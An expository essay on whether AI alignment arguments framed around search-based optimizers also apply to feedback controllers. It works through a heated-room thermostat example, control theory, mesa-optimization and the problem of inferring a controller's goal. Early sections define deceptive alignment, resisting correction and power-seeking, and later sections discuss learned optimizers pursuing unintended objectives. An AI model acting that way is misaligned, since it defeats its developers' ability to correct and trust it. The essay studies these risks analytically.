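# Whether alignment arguments built for search processes transfer to feedback controllers

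## Two kinds of optimizer: choosing among candidates and steering by feedback

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial systems pursue what their designers and users want them to pursue. Much of the writing on how this could fail describes the system as an optimizer, usually one that works by search. Such a machine considers many possible plans, scores each of them and carries out the plan with the highest score. Engineers have long built goal-directed machines that work differently. A thermostat or an autopilot measures how far some quantity is from its target, acts to shrink the gap, and measures again, without comparing alternatives. Control theory is the mathematics of such devices. (The term "AI control", which refers to overseeing AI models that their developers do not trust, is unrelated.) Nobody writes the inner workings of a trained neural network by hand, and a given network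 may resemble either kind of machine, so it matters whether arguments about search also apply to feedback controllers.

The arguments concern five dangers. Proxy overoptimization, also known as Goodhart's law, is the pursuit of a measurable stand-in so hard that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources and options because they help with many different goals. A system resists correction when it acts to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal. A deceptively aligned system behaves as training rewards so that training won't remove a different goal it already has.

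### How small a target

The usual notion of an optimizer goes back in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which grades an optimizer by the size of the target it hits. The recipe needs an ordering of outcomes from worst to best and some way of counting or weighting them. Take the outcome that the optimizer achieved, count every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. If all outcomes are equally likely, the fraction is the chance that a blind draw would have done as well. Because real achievements are wildly improbable by this standard (a trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book would not come near a play by Shakespeare), Yudkowsky took a logarithm and expressed the result in bits:

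optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes, or a quarter, are at least as good as the one achieved, so the result counts as 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits, an example from *Optimization*, an entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, the web forum where most of this debate took place.

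The formula can apply to a chess player, an engineer or natural selection because it doesn't depend on how the outcome came about. But it does depend on what counts as "all outcomes" and on how likely each would have been without the optimizer. A program that picks the best item from a list already has its alternatives, but for anything that acts in the world, somebody has to supply them. *How to measure optimisation power*, a reply to the proposal, raises this objection by asking what exactly a million random tries is.

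### A heated room

One heated room is enough to show the difficulty, and it also supplies the vocabulary of feedback. Let T be the temperature of the room and T_out the temperature outside. At every time step the room loses a tenth of the difference between them, and the heater adds u degrees, where u can be anything from 0 to 3:

T(next) = T + 0.1 (T_out − T) + u

The occupants want the room at 20 degrees. When it is 0 degrees outside, a room at 20 loses 2 degrees per step, so heating it by 2 degrees per step keeps it there.

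Control engineers call the room the plant, the part of the world that a controller acts on. The thermometer is the sensor, the heater is the actuator, and 20 degrees is the set point. A change in the weather is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the set point. The error is the difference between the set point and the temperature, 20 − T.

The crudest policy fixes the heating at 2 and ignores the thermometer, which engineers call open-loop control. It works until the weather changes. When it is −5 outside, the room cools to 15. Closed-loop control uses the thermometer reading to set the heating. Its simplest form is proportional control, u = K × (20 − T), where K is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller responds to a given error.

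With a gain of 0.4 the room settles at 16 degrees, where the error is 4 and the heating, 1.6, equals the heat the room loses. It cannot settle at 20, because at 20 the error is zero and so is the heating. The feedback still reduces the effect of a change in the weather. When the outside temperature drops to −5, the room cools by one degree, to 15, whereas with the fixed heater it cooled by five. A higher gain brings the room closer to its set point, to 18 degrees at a gain of 0.9, but beyond that the controller starts to overcorrect. At a gain of 2 the temperature keeps swinging between about 18.4 and 19.6, and only the heater's upper limit stops the swings from growing. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), a standard textbook, shows the same tradeoff in a different system. As the gain rises from 1 to 2 to 5, the remaining error shrinks from 50 to 33 to 17 percent of the requested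 change while the oscillation worsens, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

Integral action removes the leftover error. The controller keeps a running total of past errors, multiplies it by a second gain, and adds the result to the heating. While the room is too cold, the total grows and the heating rises with it, so the room can settle only when the error is zero. Suppose the room has settled at 16 degrees and we add an integral term with a gain of 0.05. The room reaches 18.6 degrees after ten steps and 19.6 after twenty. If the outside temperature then falls to −5, the heating rises to the required 2.5, even though the controller has no outdoor thermometer and no formula for heat loss. Åström and Murray prove that if a loop with integral action reaches a steady state, the error there is zero, even when the plant is nonlinear.

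The proof assumes that a steady state exists, but there may not be one when an actuator reaches its limit. At −15 degrees outside, this heater can hold the room at only 15 degrees, whatever the controller does. The running total of the error keeps growing, so when the weather turns mild, the heater stays on long after it should have stopped. Engineers call this windup and have standard cures for it. Much of industry uses these simple rules. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97 percent of the regulatory controllers belonged to this family. The full version of the controller adds a third term for how fast the error is changing.

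A thermostat compares a reading with a set point, but it never compares one level of heating with another. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's formula, because the score depends on what we assume would have happened without the controller. Suppose the controller has brought the room to within half a degree of 20, with 0 degrees outside. If every temperature from 0 to 30 was equally likely beforehand (the range that constant heating could produce in this weather), then one-thirtieth of that range was at least as good, and the controller has exerted 4.9 bits of optimization. If the alternative was a heater stuck at heating level 2, the room would have been at 20 anyway, and the score is zero. If the alternative was no heating, a warm room had no chance at all, and the score has no upper bound. The score varies even though the thermostat and the room are the same in all three cases. One commenter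 on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default is basically the entire problem.

### Demski's division

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, concluded that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process, which *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) calls selection and control. A typical selection process is an algorithm such as simulated annealing, which constructs a candidate (a set of weights for a neural network, say), evaluates it, tries another, and after many rounds outputs a single choice. A heat-seeking missile is a typical control process because it uses its sensors to steer during a single flight.

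The most visible difference is that a selection process can generate any candidate in its space and discard it, while a controller gets only one attempt. The room's controller cannot rerun the evening with different heating. The feedback also differs. The annealing algorithm gets a score for each complete candidate, whereas the missile gets partial readings during flight and the full result only when it is too late to use it.

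Mistakes also have different consequences in the two kinds of optimizer. A bad candidate in a search wastes some computation but leaves the other candidates as good as before, since only the final output counts. Every action a controller takes counts, and each one changes what later actions can achieve. For example, a controller that has let the room cool to 10 degrees needs seven steps at full heat to get back to 20.

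The last contrast causes the problem with measuring optimization in bits. An observer can judge a selection process by using its explicit list of options and explicit scoring rule to compare the output with a random item. A controller follows only one path, so its "space of possibilities" consists of counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened otherwise, which the observer has to define. The scoring rule may be missing too, because a controller need not contain a representation of what it achieves. Demski calls the situation fairly objective for selection and very subjective for control.

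Demski gives no formal definition of the split between selection and control, and finds fault with each definition the post considers. Perfect feedback doesn't distinguish selection, because many search algorithms work with noisy scores and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another possible definition is that in selection, earlier choices don't change later options. The multi-armed bandit, a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown but constant odds, meets that condition, yet Demski counts it as control because every pull costs or pays real money. A better definition equates selection with offline computation, where only the end result matters, and control with online computation, where each step matters. But evolution is clearly a case of selection, and it never produces a final result. Demski suspects that the two words may describe ways of analysing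 a system more than classes of system, and admits to remaining somewhat confused. The vagueness does limited harm when checking an alignment argument, because one can still check whether each premise needs several candidates with scores attached or only a system that keeps pushing toward something.

### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski compares five examples to find the point at which something should count as an agent. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, perhaps very well, but it has essentially no sensors or actuators. A thermostat has both, and a rule that connects them. Real thermostats store the target temperature in one place, but a similar system with many sensors and actuators could correct deviations from a target that isn't stored in any one place.

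The next example is living plants, which are something like very complicated thermostats. No part of a plant obviously represents a target, yet plants achieve complex things in complex environments. A guided missile adds a world model, which it can use to predict where the object it is chasing will be. Demski, who is unsure of the engineering, assumes that the missile calculates its course from fixed formulas rather than searching among possible courses.

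The chess program is both kinds of optimizer. It acts as a controller because it plays a single game in which every move matters and none can be taken back, but it runs a selection process internally, choosing each move by examining and scoring many continuations. Engineers use the same design in model-predictive control, where a controller searches a model at every step for the best sequence of actions and carries out only the first. Demski describes putting a search inside a controller as the best known way to build a very powerful one, but thinks that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before that point in the series.

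### Trained policies and a narrower definition

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to act, involves both kinds of optimizer at different times. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that receives observations from its environment and follows a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. For the heated room, the reward could be minus the squared distance from 20 degrees. A training program might then perform selection by running thousands of gain settings through simulated evenings and keeping the one with the highest total reward. The chosen policy performs control when it heats a real room on a single evening by responding to a thermometer.

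Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, treat "policy" and "controller" as two names for the same object, and reward as cost with the sign reversed. They report that control engineers mostly set problems with a target state, where the cost is zero and nothing is left to gain, while reinforcement learning researchers often set problems without one, such as a benchmark in which a simulated robot must run as far as it can in a limited time.

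A policy shaped by selection need not predict its own success. Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, separates behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour favoured by past selection, and warns that the latter tends to generalize poorly outside the conditions that produced it. For example, a proportional gain of 1 is harmless in the original room, but in a smaller room, where each unit of heating adds two degrees instead of one, the same gain makes the temperature swing endlessly. A policy that used a correct model of the smaller room to predict the effect of its own heating could choose a gentler response.

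Training can also produce a policy that searches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), to which Demski was responding, examines that possibility. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. This definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so behaviour that happens to maximize something is not enough. For example, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because the human designer did the searching that led to a cap that holds water, and the cap does none.

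The chess program passes this test, but the thermostat fails because it stores a set point without examining alternatives. Demski's missile also fails, even though it has a world model. The LessWrong entry on optimization, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, now takes nearly the same position. It describes an optimization process as one that searches for actions and plans predicted to reach improbable states, whereas the 2008 formula did not require search. The entry still counts natural selection, which makes no predictions, as an optimizer, so the older, broader notion remains in use.

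Hubinger and colleagues needed the narrow definition to distinguish two optimizers. The base optimizer is the learning algorithm, which searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the network it finds also conducts a search, for an objective of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the base optimizer's, because the programmers wrote only the base optimizer's.

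A network that pursued its own objective by feedback alone, which one might call a mesa-controller, falls outside the definition, but Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to have shown that it would be safe. Their underlying worry is a system that pushes the world toward a coherent but unsafe objective. In a footnote, they assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Demski thought that excluding controllers "isn't obviously right". A trained system with no search inside might still optimize powerfully for the wrong thing. This might cause severe misalignment, though in Demski's view not a betrayal that the system had explicitly planned. Demski added that nobody understood learned optimizers well enough to hold such views with confidence.

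## Where the two kinds overlap

A controller that searches can behave exactly like one that does not, as the heated room shows. The room's equation can be regrouped as T(next) = 0.9T + 0.1T_out + u, and the heater can still add 0 to 3 degrees per step.

Model-predictive control with a one-step look-ahead can run the heater. At every step, a program goes through the heating levels from 0 to 3 in small increments, uses the equation to predict the next temperature for each, and picks the level whose prediction is closest to 20 degrees. If the room is at 19 degrees and it is 0 outside, the program predicts 17.1 degrees with no heating, 19.1 at level 2, and 20.1 at level 3. It picks 2.9, for which it predicts exactly 20.

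A little algebra makes the program unnecessary. Replacing T(next) with 20 and solving for u gives

u = 20 − 0.9T − 0.1T_out

The result is clipped to the range 0 to 3. For a room at 19 degrees with 0 outside, the formula gives 2.9 again, and apart from rounding it matches the search at every other temperature too. It is also a kind of thermostat, because it can be written as u = 0.9 (20 − T) + 0.1 (20 − T_out), which is proportional control with a gain of 0.9 plus a term that replaces the heat a 20-degree room loses. Without that term, a gain of 0.9 left the room at 18 degrees.

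An observer who saw only the temperatures and heating levels could not tell which of the two controllers the room had. So if an argument for expecting harm depends only on what a system does in a fixed setting, it applies to both controllers or to neither.

### Searching in advance

Model-predictive control solves an optimization problem at every step, which can take too long for a fast machine, so engineers replace the search with a formula on purpose. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) presents an algorithm that solves the problem in advance for all the states the plant might be in. It works for plants that obey linear equations, as the room does, with limits on the inputs and states and a penalty on squared errors. The result, known as explicit model-predictive control, is a piecewise linear function in which each region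 of states has its own linear formula and the formulas agree at the borders. The running controller only has to find the right region and evaluate its formula.

According to *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000), the precomputed controller has all the stability and performance properties of the original model predictive controller. The survey *Explicit approaches to constrained model predictive control* (2004) lists high sampling rates, reliability and simple software as the practical advantages of precomputing.

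The room's formula has three pieces. When it is 0 outside, the heater runs at full power below 18.9 degrees, stays off above 22.2, and follows a sloping line in between. Looking further ahead makes the formula more complicated. Suppose the room is at 20 degrees with 0 outside, and the forecast for the next step is −15, when the room will lose 3.5 degrees, half a degree more than the heater can replace. The one-step controller heats by 2 now, and the room then drops to 19.5. A controller that minimizes the squared errors over both steps heats by 2.25 now, which takes the room to 20.25 and then to 19.7. If the heater could add 4 degrees, the best level now would again be 2, because the room would not need preheating. The right action can depend on a limit that the heater has not yet reached, so the precomputed controller needs different formulas for different combinations of limits.

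Manum, Narasimhan and Skogestad (2007), in *A new approach to explicit MPC using self-optimizing control*, reached the same kind of controller by starting with a simple controller and asking what it should hold constant to keep a plant running optimally. They used the answer to rederive the results of Bemporad and colleagues. In the room, that quantity is u + 0.9T + 0.1T_out, with a set point of 20. A feedback rule that keeps this sum at 20, as far as the heater allows, does everything the search does.

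### Changing the goal, the limits or the room

Changing the target from 20 to 22 degrees is equally easy in both controllers, since each contains the number 20 in one place. But suppose the occupants want to lower their energy bill by adding a penalty of a quarter of u² to the squared temperature error. In the search program, they change the scoring rule, and the same loop finds the new best heating level, which is 2.3 for a room at 19 degrees. The formula has to be derived again, and becomes u = 0.8 × (20 − 0.9T − 0.1T_out). If the engineer had stored the formula as a table of temperatures and heating levels, even the change to 22 degrees would mean recomputing the table.

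With a stronger heater, the one-step formula needs only a higher cap, but the two-step controller also needs a different preheating rule. A search program that takes the heater's limit as an input can work out the new plan at the next step. The precomputed version has to be recalculated unless its designers included the limit among the quantities that could vary.

Both controllers at first respond in the same way to a change in the room itself. Suppose a draughty window raises the heat loss from 10 to 12 percent of the temperature difference per step. Both controllers still rely on the old figure, so with 0 degrees outside, both let the room settle at 19.6. The search program keeps predicting that the next temperature will be 20, although it is 19.6 each time. The search program does better only when a person or another program corrects the figure in its model. Integral control, which has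 neither a model nor a search, would bring the room to 20 without that correction.

### Six properties

The contrast between selection and control combines at least six properties. One is whether a system compares candidates, which means generating several outputs and choosing among them by some score. Another is whether it evaluates them in a model, which means the scores come from predictions. Natural selection compares candidates without a model, because its scores depend on whether organisms actually live or die.

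An objective is open-ended if more is always better, as it is for the robot that must run as far as it can. The room's search program has a set point instead. An extremum-seeking controller has an open-ended objective but works without a model. It makes small changes to its input and keeps adjusting it in whichever direction raises a measured quantity.

A system looks ahead if its present action depends on a prediction. The formula does this without comparing anything, since 0.9T + 0.1T_out is the temperature to expect at the next step with the heater off. A system is retargetable while running if changing one input or component gives it a different goal, as turning a thermostat's dial does. Some systems get only one path, with no reset. *Control vs Selection*, an essay that applies Demski's distinction to civilization, illustrates a system that can reset with a device that teleports its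 user to any point in space and back, so the user could look for a target by visiting one place after another.

| System | Compares candidates | Evaluates in a model | Open-ended objective | Looks ahead | Retargetable while running | One path, no reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Formula for the room | no | no | no | one step | set point only | yes |
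| One-step search | yes | yes | no | one step | yes | yes |
| Chess program | yes | yes | no, a win is enough | many moves | yes | yes |
| Running robot with a trained policy and no search | no | no | yes, in training | no | no | yes |
| Program that tunes a thermostat in simulation | yes | yes | no | a whole evening | yes | no |

An argument for expecting misalignment may need only one or two of these properties. For instance, an argument about open-ended objectives would apply to the running robot even though it never compares two actions.

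### When the optimizing happens

Several writers have tried to reduce the bundle to a single distinction. Under Demski's test, which separates offline from online computation, both of the room's controllers are control processes because every heating decision affects the occupants. But the search program also does some offline work within each step, when it considers leaving a cold room unheated without chilling anyone. The formula's offline work happened earlier, when an engineer solved the equation. The test therefore works better for classifying stages of work than for classifying whole machines. *Selection vs Control* describes a similar split in reinforcement learning, which was first used for online problems but is now often used offline to produce effective agents.

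*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) also distinguishes optimizers by when they do their computation. A direct optimizer computes the best response to each situation as it arises, and Millidge counts model-predictive control as an example. An amortized optimizer learns a function from a set of situations and good responses, and afterwards only evaluates that function. Training takes a lot of computation, but it is spread over many later uses that each take little. Policies from model-free reinforcement learning, which acts without planning, are amortized optimizers.

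The room's formula resembles an amortized optimizer when it runs, but nobody trained it on examples. An engineer could instead have run the search for thousands of situations, with outdoor temperatures between −5 and 15, and trained a neural network on the results. Within that range, the network and the formula might give nearly the same levels. At −9 outside, the formula still gives the correct level of 2.9 for a room at 20 degrees, but the network's output may be wrong. "Amortized" therefore covers both computing in advance and learning from examples, and only learning from examples introduces the risk of errors in unfamiliar conditions.

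Millidge's claims about safety depend on the amortized agent's behaviour being learned. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its previous behaviour. Millidge expects an amortized agent to stay mostly close to its previous behaviour, because its abilities in new situations depend on how well the learned function generalizes. Sudden jumps in capability would be less likely, and developers could influence the agent through its training data as well as its reward.

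Commenters objected that one can describe almost anything as learning a distribution, and that this description does not make it benign. One added that with enough exploration, the training data would include the unwanted solutions a direct optimizer would find, so the agent would learn those too. The formula for the room slightly supports this objection, since it reproduces every action of the search, good or bad.

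Another commenter noted a comparable pair in language models. A developer can generate many answers to a question and pick the one rated highest by a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. Or the developer can use the same reward model during training, so that the language model gives a highly rated answer on the first attempt.

David Manheim, in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019), treats selection and control as the ends of a continuum and adds an extreme case, direct solution, which means calculating the best answer without searching through candidates. The room's formula is a direct solution in this sense, although it is not direct optimization in Millidge's sense. Manheim's example is the development of a rocket. Engineers solve simplified equations, search through designs in simulation, build and test a few, and finally launch one, which its guidance system has to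 steer on a single flight.

Much of what changes between simulation and launch is how much time and other resources a trial takes. Demski argues that as the resources needed to evaluate a candidate grow without bound, the optimizer can no longer filter its options and has to make its only attempt a good one. For the room, testing a heating level in the model takes almost no time, while testing it in the world takes up part of somebody's evening.

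### Where the candidates are

Demski felt that the offline/online test missed something, and suggested that the difference is closer to the one between a map and its territory. We judge a selection process by how well it picks the high-scoring options in its model, and a controller by what happens in the world. In the draughty room, the search program is a perfect selector because at every step it finds a heating level for which its model predicts exactly 20 degrees, but as a controller it misses by 0.4 degrees. The formula misses by the same amount, but we can't judge it as a selector because it has no list of options to choose from.

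*Search in territory vs search in map* (Wentworth, 2021) develops this reading with an example in which one must find the rock in a pile that comes closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. With a balance scale, one can take the rocks one by one, throw away any that outweigh the reference, and keep the heaviest of the rest. Or one can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same algorithm on the numbers instead of the rocks.

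The spreadsheet takes more effort at first, but it can then be used to answer other questions, such as which rocks together weigh ten kilograms. The balance method needs fewer assumptions, because typing errors and mislabelled rocks can't affect it. Wentworth sees the same advantage in feedback controllers, many of which work well even with a somewhat inaccurate model of the plant.

By this standard, the search program searches a map. The formula is harder to classify, because an engineer used a map to derive it. Wentworth answers that a controller can minimize an expected cost under some model without representing the model or optimizing over it, so the running formula belongs with the territory. Some commenters thought the two differed only in degree, or in where the information is stored. They have a point, since the 0.9 and the 0.1 in the formula come straight from the room's equation.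 But Wentworth's observation that a map can serve many tasks still holds, because the equation can also predict how cold the room will be by morning if the heater fails, while the formula gives only how much to heat now.

### Judging by behaviour alone

Alex Flint classifies systems by where they end up, regardless of their inner workings. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Here the system is the whole room, including the heater and controller. The search version and the formula version both qualify, because they bring the room back toward 20 degrees from the same starting temperatures and after the same disturbances. A capped bottle of water does not qualify, because if a drop gets out, nothing tends to bring it back.

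Flint's definition also removes much of the distinction between a search algorithm and a feedback loop. A computer can find the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting an estimate x in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone changes the estimate to a nearby number while the program is running, the next steps correct the error, much as a thermostat corrects for an open window. The definition fits algebra less easily, because solving for the best answer in a single step is surely optimization but involves no intermediate estimate to disturb.

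Whether a system is an optimizing system can depend on the target chosen. A satellite without engines does not tend to return to its orbit after a push, so it is not an optimizing system relative to that orbit. But if air resistance slowly drags it down, it does tend to end up as wreckage on the ground, so it can count as one relative to that outcome.

Flint grades optimizing systems partly by how easily a tiny physical change could give them a new target. Changing a few memory cells can send a robot to a different destination, but changing a tree's target leaf shape would mean editing the DNA in all of its cells. The room's two controllers are like the robot because each stores the number 20 in one place, while a controller that used the engineer's long table would be more like the tree. This difference doesn't show in ordinary operation, but it matters to anyone who wants to correct a system.

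### Loops inside loops

Most capable systems combine the two processes, and either one can contain the other. Model-predictive control, for example, puts a selection process inside a controller. One reply under Millidge's post explains why such controllers search again at every step instead of following one long plan. Small errors in the model or in the actions compound, so a long-range plan soon becomes worthless unless the controller keeps adjusting it to what it observes. Whether training can produce this kind of planning inside a neural network is a separate empirical question.

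A search algorithm, in turn, has to control its own search. As *Selection vs Control* points out, the algorithm cannot recover the computing time it spends on each evaluation, so choosing what to examine next is a control problem whose target is to find a good candidate quickly. Some algorithms also build a model of which candidates are likely to score well. When each evaluation takes a lot of computing time, it can be worth searching that model for the most informative candidate to evaluate next. The overall selection process then contains a controller, which contains a second selection process.

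Selection also produces controllers, through training or evolution. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen describes many such systems as a slow outer process that constrains a fast inner one. For example, bankruptcy is a wasteful way to correct firms, but it depends on whether a firm really makes money. Managers' planning methods are much faster but may optimize for the wrong thing.

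*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a summary of Millidge's post, treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum. Go-playing programs such as AlphaGo use a learned function to decide which moves their search should examine. According to the same summary, the results of a search can also become better training data for the learned function.

*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) starts from the intuitive picture that selection forms the outer loop and control the inner one. A high-school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer toward it, so they first have to select a plan. A chief executive mostly tries to keep the company on a steady upward course. Similarly, a dancer selects a piece to learn, then uses control to perform it.

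In his essay, Richard Ngo then suggests that the criteria by which people select come from another control process. People think of themselves as, for example, good or successful, and constantly adjust their lives to maintain that self-image. They choose goals and plans that fit it and avoid evidence that doesn't. On this view, a person's outermost loop is a control process whose set point is their self-image.

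One commenter objected that the student's choice was not selection in Demski's sense, because the student can live out only one career. A clearer case would be a dancer who learned six dances and asked a coach to pick the best. Another commenter asked where identities come from. Someone replied that each identity comes from earlier ones, and ultimately from whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded in the past. Natural selection shaped that chemistry, so there is also a selection process outside Ngo's outermost loop.

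## In what sense a feedback controller has a goal

A system is misaligned if it pursues a goal other than the one its designers or users intended, so anyone who calls a feedback controller misaligned has to know its goal. A chess program contains an explicit scoring rule, but a thermostat has only a dial, and a trained network that uses feedback control may have neither.

### Purpose as feedback

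*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines an object's behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. This definition depends only on what the object does in response to its surroundings, not on its internal structure. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, and it helped to found cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and organisms.

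Rosenblueth and colleagues held that only some machines have purposes of their own. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move toward any particular final state. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does have its own purpose, because it steers by how far off target it still is. They held that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the action. They applied this requirement loosely, since they also counted a snake's strike as purposeful, though it is too fast to adjust once it has started. They didn't require prediction, so an amoeba that follows whatever attracts it qualifies, as does a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be. They never mention comparing alternatives, so on their account a controller can have a goal without search.

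Their definition also resolved the old puzzle of how a goal, which is a future state, could cause present behaviour. In a feedback loop, the present error causes the behaviour. They admitted that their definition of purpose was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

According to Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), a philosophical survey of goals and functions, Rosenblueth and Wiener in 1950 rejected the view that a machine's goal is whatever its designer intended. They pointed out that a complex weapon could turn out to persistently pursue targets its designers never intended, which would make it a misaligned controller.

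### Missing goals and rival goals

A system can't get feedback from a goal that doesn't exist. Tugby's example is scientists searching for a chemical element that isn't there. A missile that chases a decoy has a related problem, because it never reaches the target we would naturally call its goal. In such cases, it is hard to tell from the system's behavior alone what it was trying to do. For example, when a baby cries at night and nobody comes, the goal could have been to be fed, cuddled or played with.

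Several goals can fit even when a system settles down nicely. With a gain of 0.4 and 0 degrees outside, the heated room settles at 16 degrees, although the dial is at 20. The controller's rule is u = 0.4 (20 − T), which is the same as u = 1.6 + 0.4 (16 − T), since both come to 8 − 0.4T. We can describe the controller as aiming at 20 and falling short, or as aiming at 16, with 1.6 degrees of background heating, and succeeding. No record of temperatures and heating levels could tell us which description is right. (Trained agents raise the same difficulty: in the video game CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "go right" can fit the training levels equally well.)

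One repair is to define a system's goal by what it would do in other circumstances. Suppose a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. By this definition, it wants to get out if it would leave when the door opened. But if it is freezing outside, the dog may feel the cold and stay in, even though getting out was its goal. Adding "provided its goal doesn't change" handles this case but makes the definition circular.

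Another repair requires the system to contain a representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. This favours 20 degrees over 16 as the thermostat's goal. Tugby reports the objection that only something like a mind can represent anything. An engineer can correct the thermostat without settling that question, because turning the dial to 22 moves the room's resting temperature to 17.6. A harder case is a controller whose wiring computes 8 − 0.4T directly and stores neither 20 nor 16.

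Behavioural definitions can also count too many things as goal-directed. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after every push, from any side. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries five extra conditions for excluding such cases and finds that each one either still includes some marble or pendulum or excludes real goal-directed systems, such as the kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood. Bedau concludes that a value-free account can't work. Other philosophers either accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree or exclude it because it has no sensor or feedback mechanism. Flint's definition of an optimizing system depends only on where things end up, so it includes the marble.

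### Which controllers are optimal for something

Engineers have a more exact version of the question. Optimal control normally starts with a cost and works out the controller that minimizes it. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, instead asked which criteria would lead to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman gave a complete analysis for linear plants with one control input, linear controllers and quadratic costs.

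A small example shows what the analysis involves. Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its target, and suppose that the deviation grows when left alone. The plant is

x′ = x + u

where x′ is the rate of change of x and u is the controller's action. With proportional control, u = −kx, this becomes x′ = (1 − k)x. The deviation dies away if the gain k is above 1 and grows if k is below 1.

Now suppose that the cost is the total over time of qx² + u², where q sets how much a deviation matters relative to effort. If the deviation starts at 1, then for k above 1 the total of x² is 1/(2(k − 1)) and the total of u² is k² times as much. The whole cost is therefore (q + k²)/(2(k − 1)). Setting its derivative with respect to k to zero gives the condition for the best gain:

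q = k(k − 2)

| Gain k | Total squared error | Total squared effort | q for which k is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8 |

A gain of 3 is optimal for the cost 3x² + u². A gain of 1.5 also stabilizes the plant, but the weight on x² would have to be −0.75, which rewards deviation, for that gain to be optimal. It is therefore not optimal for any non-negative cost of this form, because a gain of 2 leaves less error and uses less control effort. With a gain of 1.5, the deviation shrinks more slowly, so the controller has to act against it for longer.

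Kalman found a general condition for optimality that doesn't involve any cost. It uses the return difference, which is what you get if you cut the feedback loop, send in a signal of size one, and subtract what comes back from what went in. A stable linear controller is optimal if and only if the size of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. In the example, the condition holds at every frequency if it holds for very slow signals. For them the size is k − 1, so the gain must be at least 2. Kalman connected this condition with the classical reason for using feedback, which is to reduce the effect of variations in a system's components.

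So within this family of costs, calling a controller optimal does rule something out. But if any cost is allowed, the restriction disappears. Consider the cost

(u + kx)²

The cost is zero when u = −kx and positive otherwise. Every gain is therefore optimal for its own version of this cost, including a gain of 0.5, which lets the deviation grow forever. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, also warn that even an unstable system counts as optimal under a suitable loss function. They wanted to infer what human operators minimize when steering a machine. They adopted Kalman's restrictions to keep the question from becoming trivial, but their results were inconclusive.

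Even if a reasonable cost function fits a controller's behavior, others may fit it too. Obermayer and Muckler cite a 1958 result about predicting signals with normally distributed noise. The predictor that minimizes the mean squared error also minimizes any other measure that rises symmetrically with the size of the error. We therefore couldn't tell which measure the designer cared about by watching the predictor.

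### Everything maximizes something

Writers on AI risk later ran into the same problem. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent maximizes expected utility if it chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent that does anything else is following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, someone who would pay a cent each time to swap an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple can lose three cents and end up with the same fruit. This seemed to imply that a very capable AI system, which wouldn't make such mistakes, would single-mindedly pursue a goal.

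Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the objection with a creature that only twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history, the creature is a perfect maximizer. Similarly, the controller u = −kx perfectly minimizes the cost function (u + kx)², which penalizes any departure from that control law.

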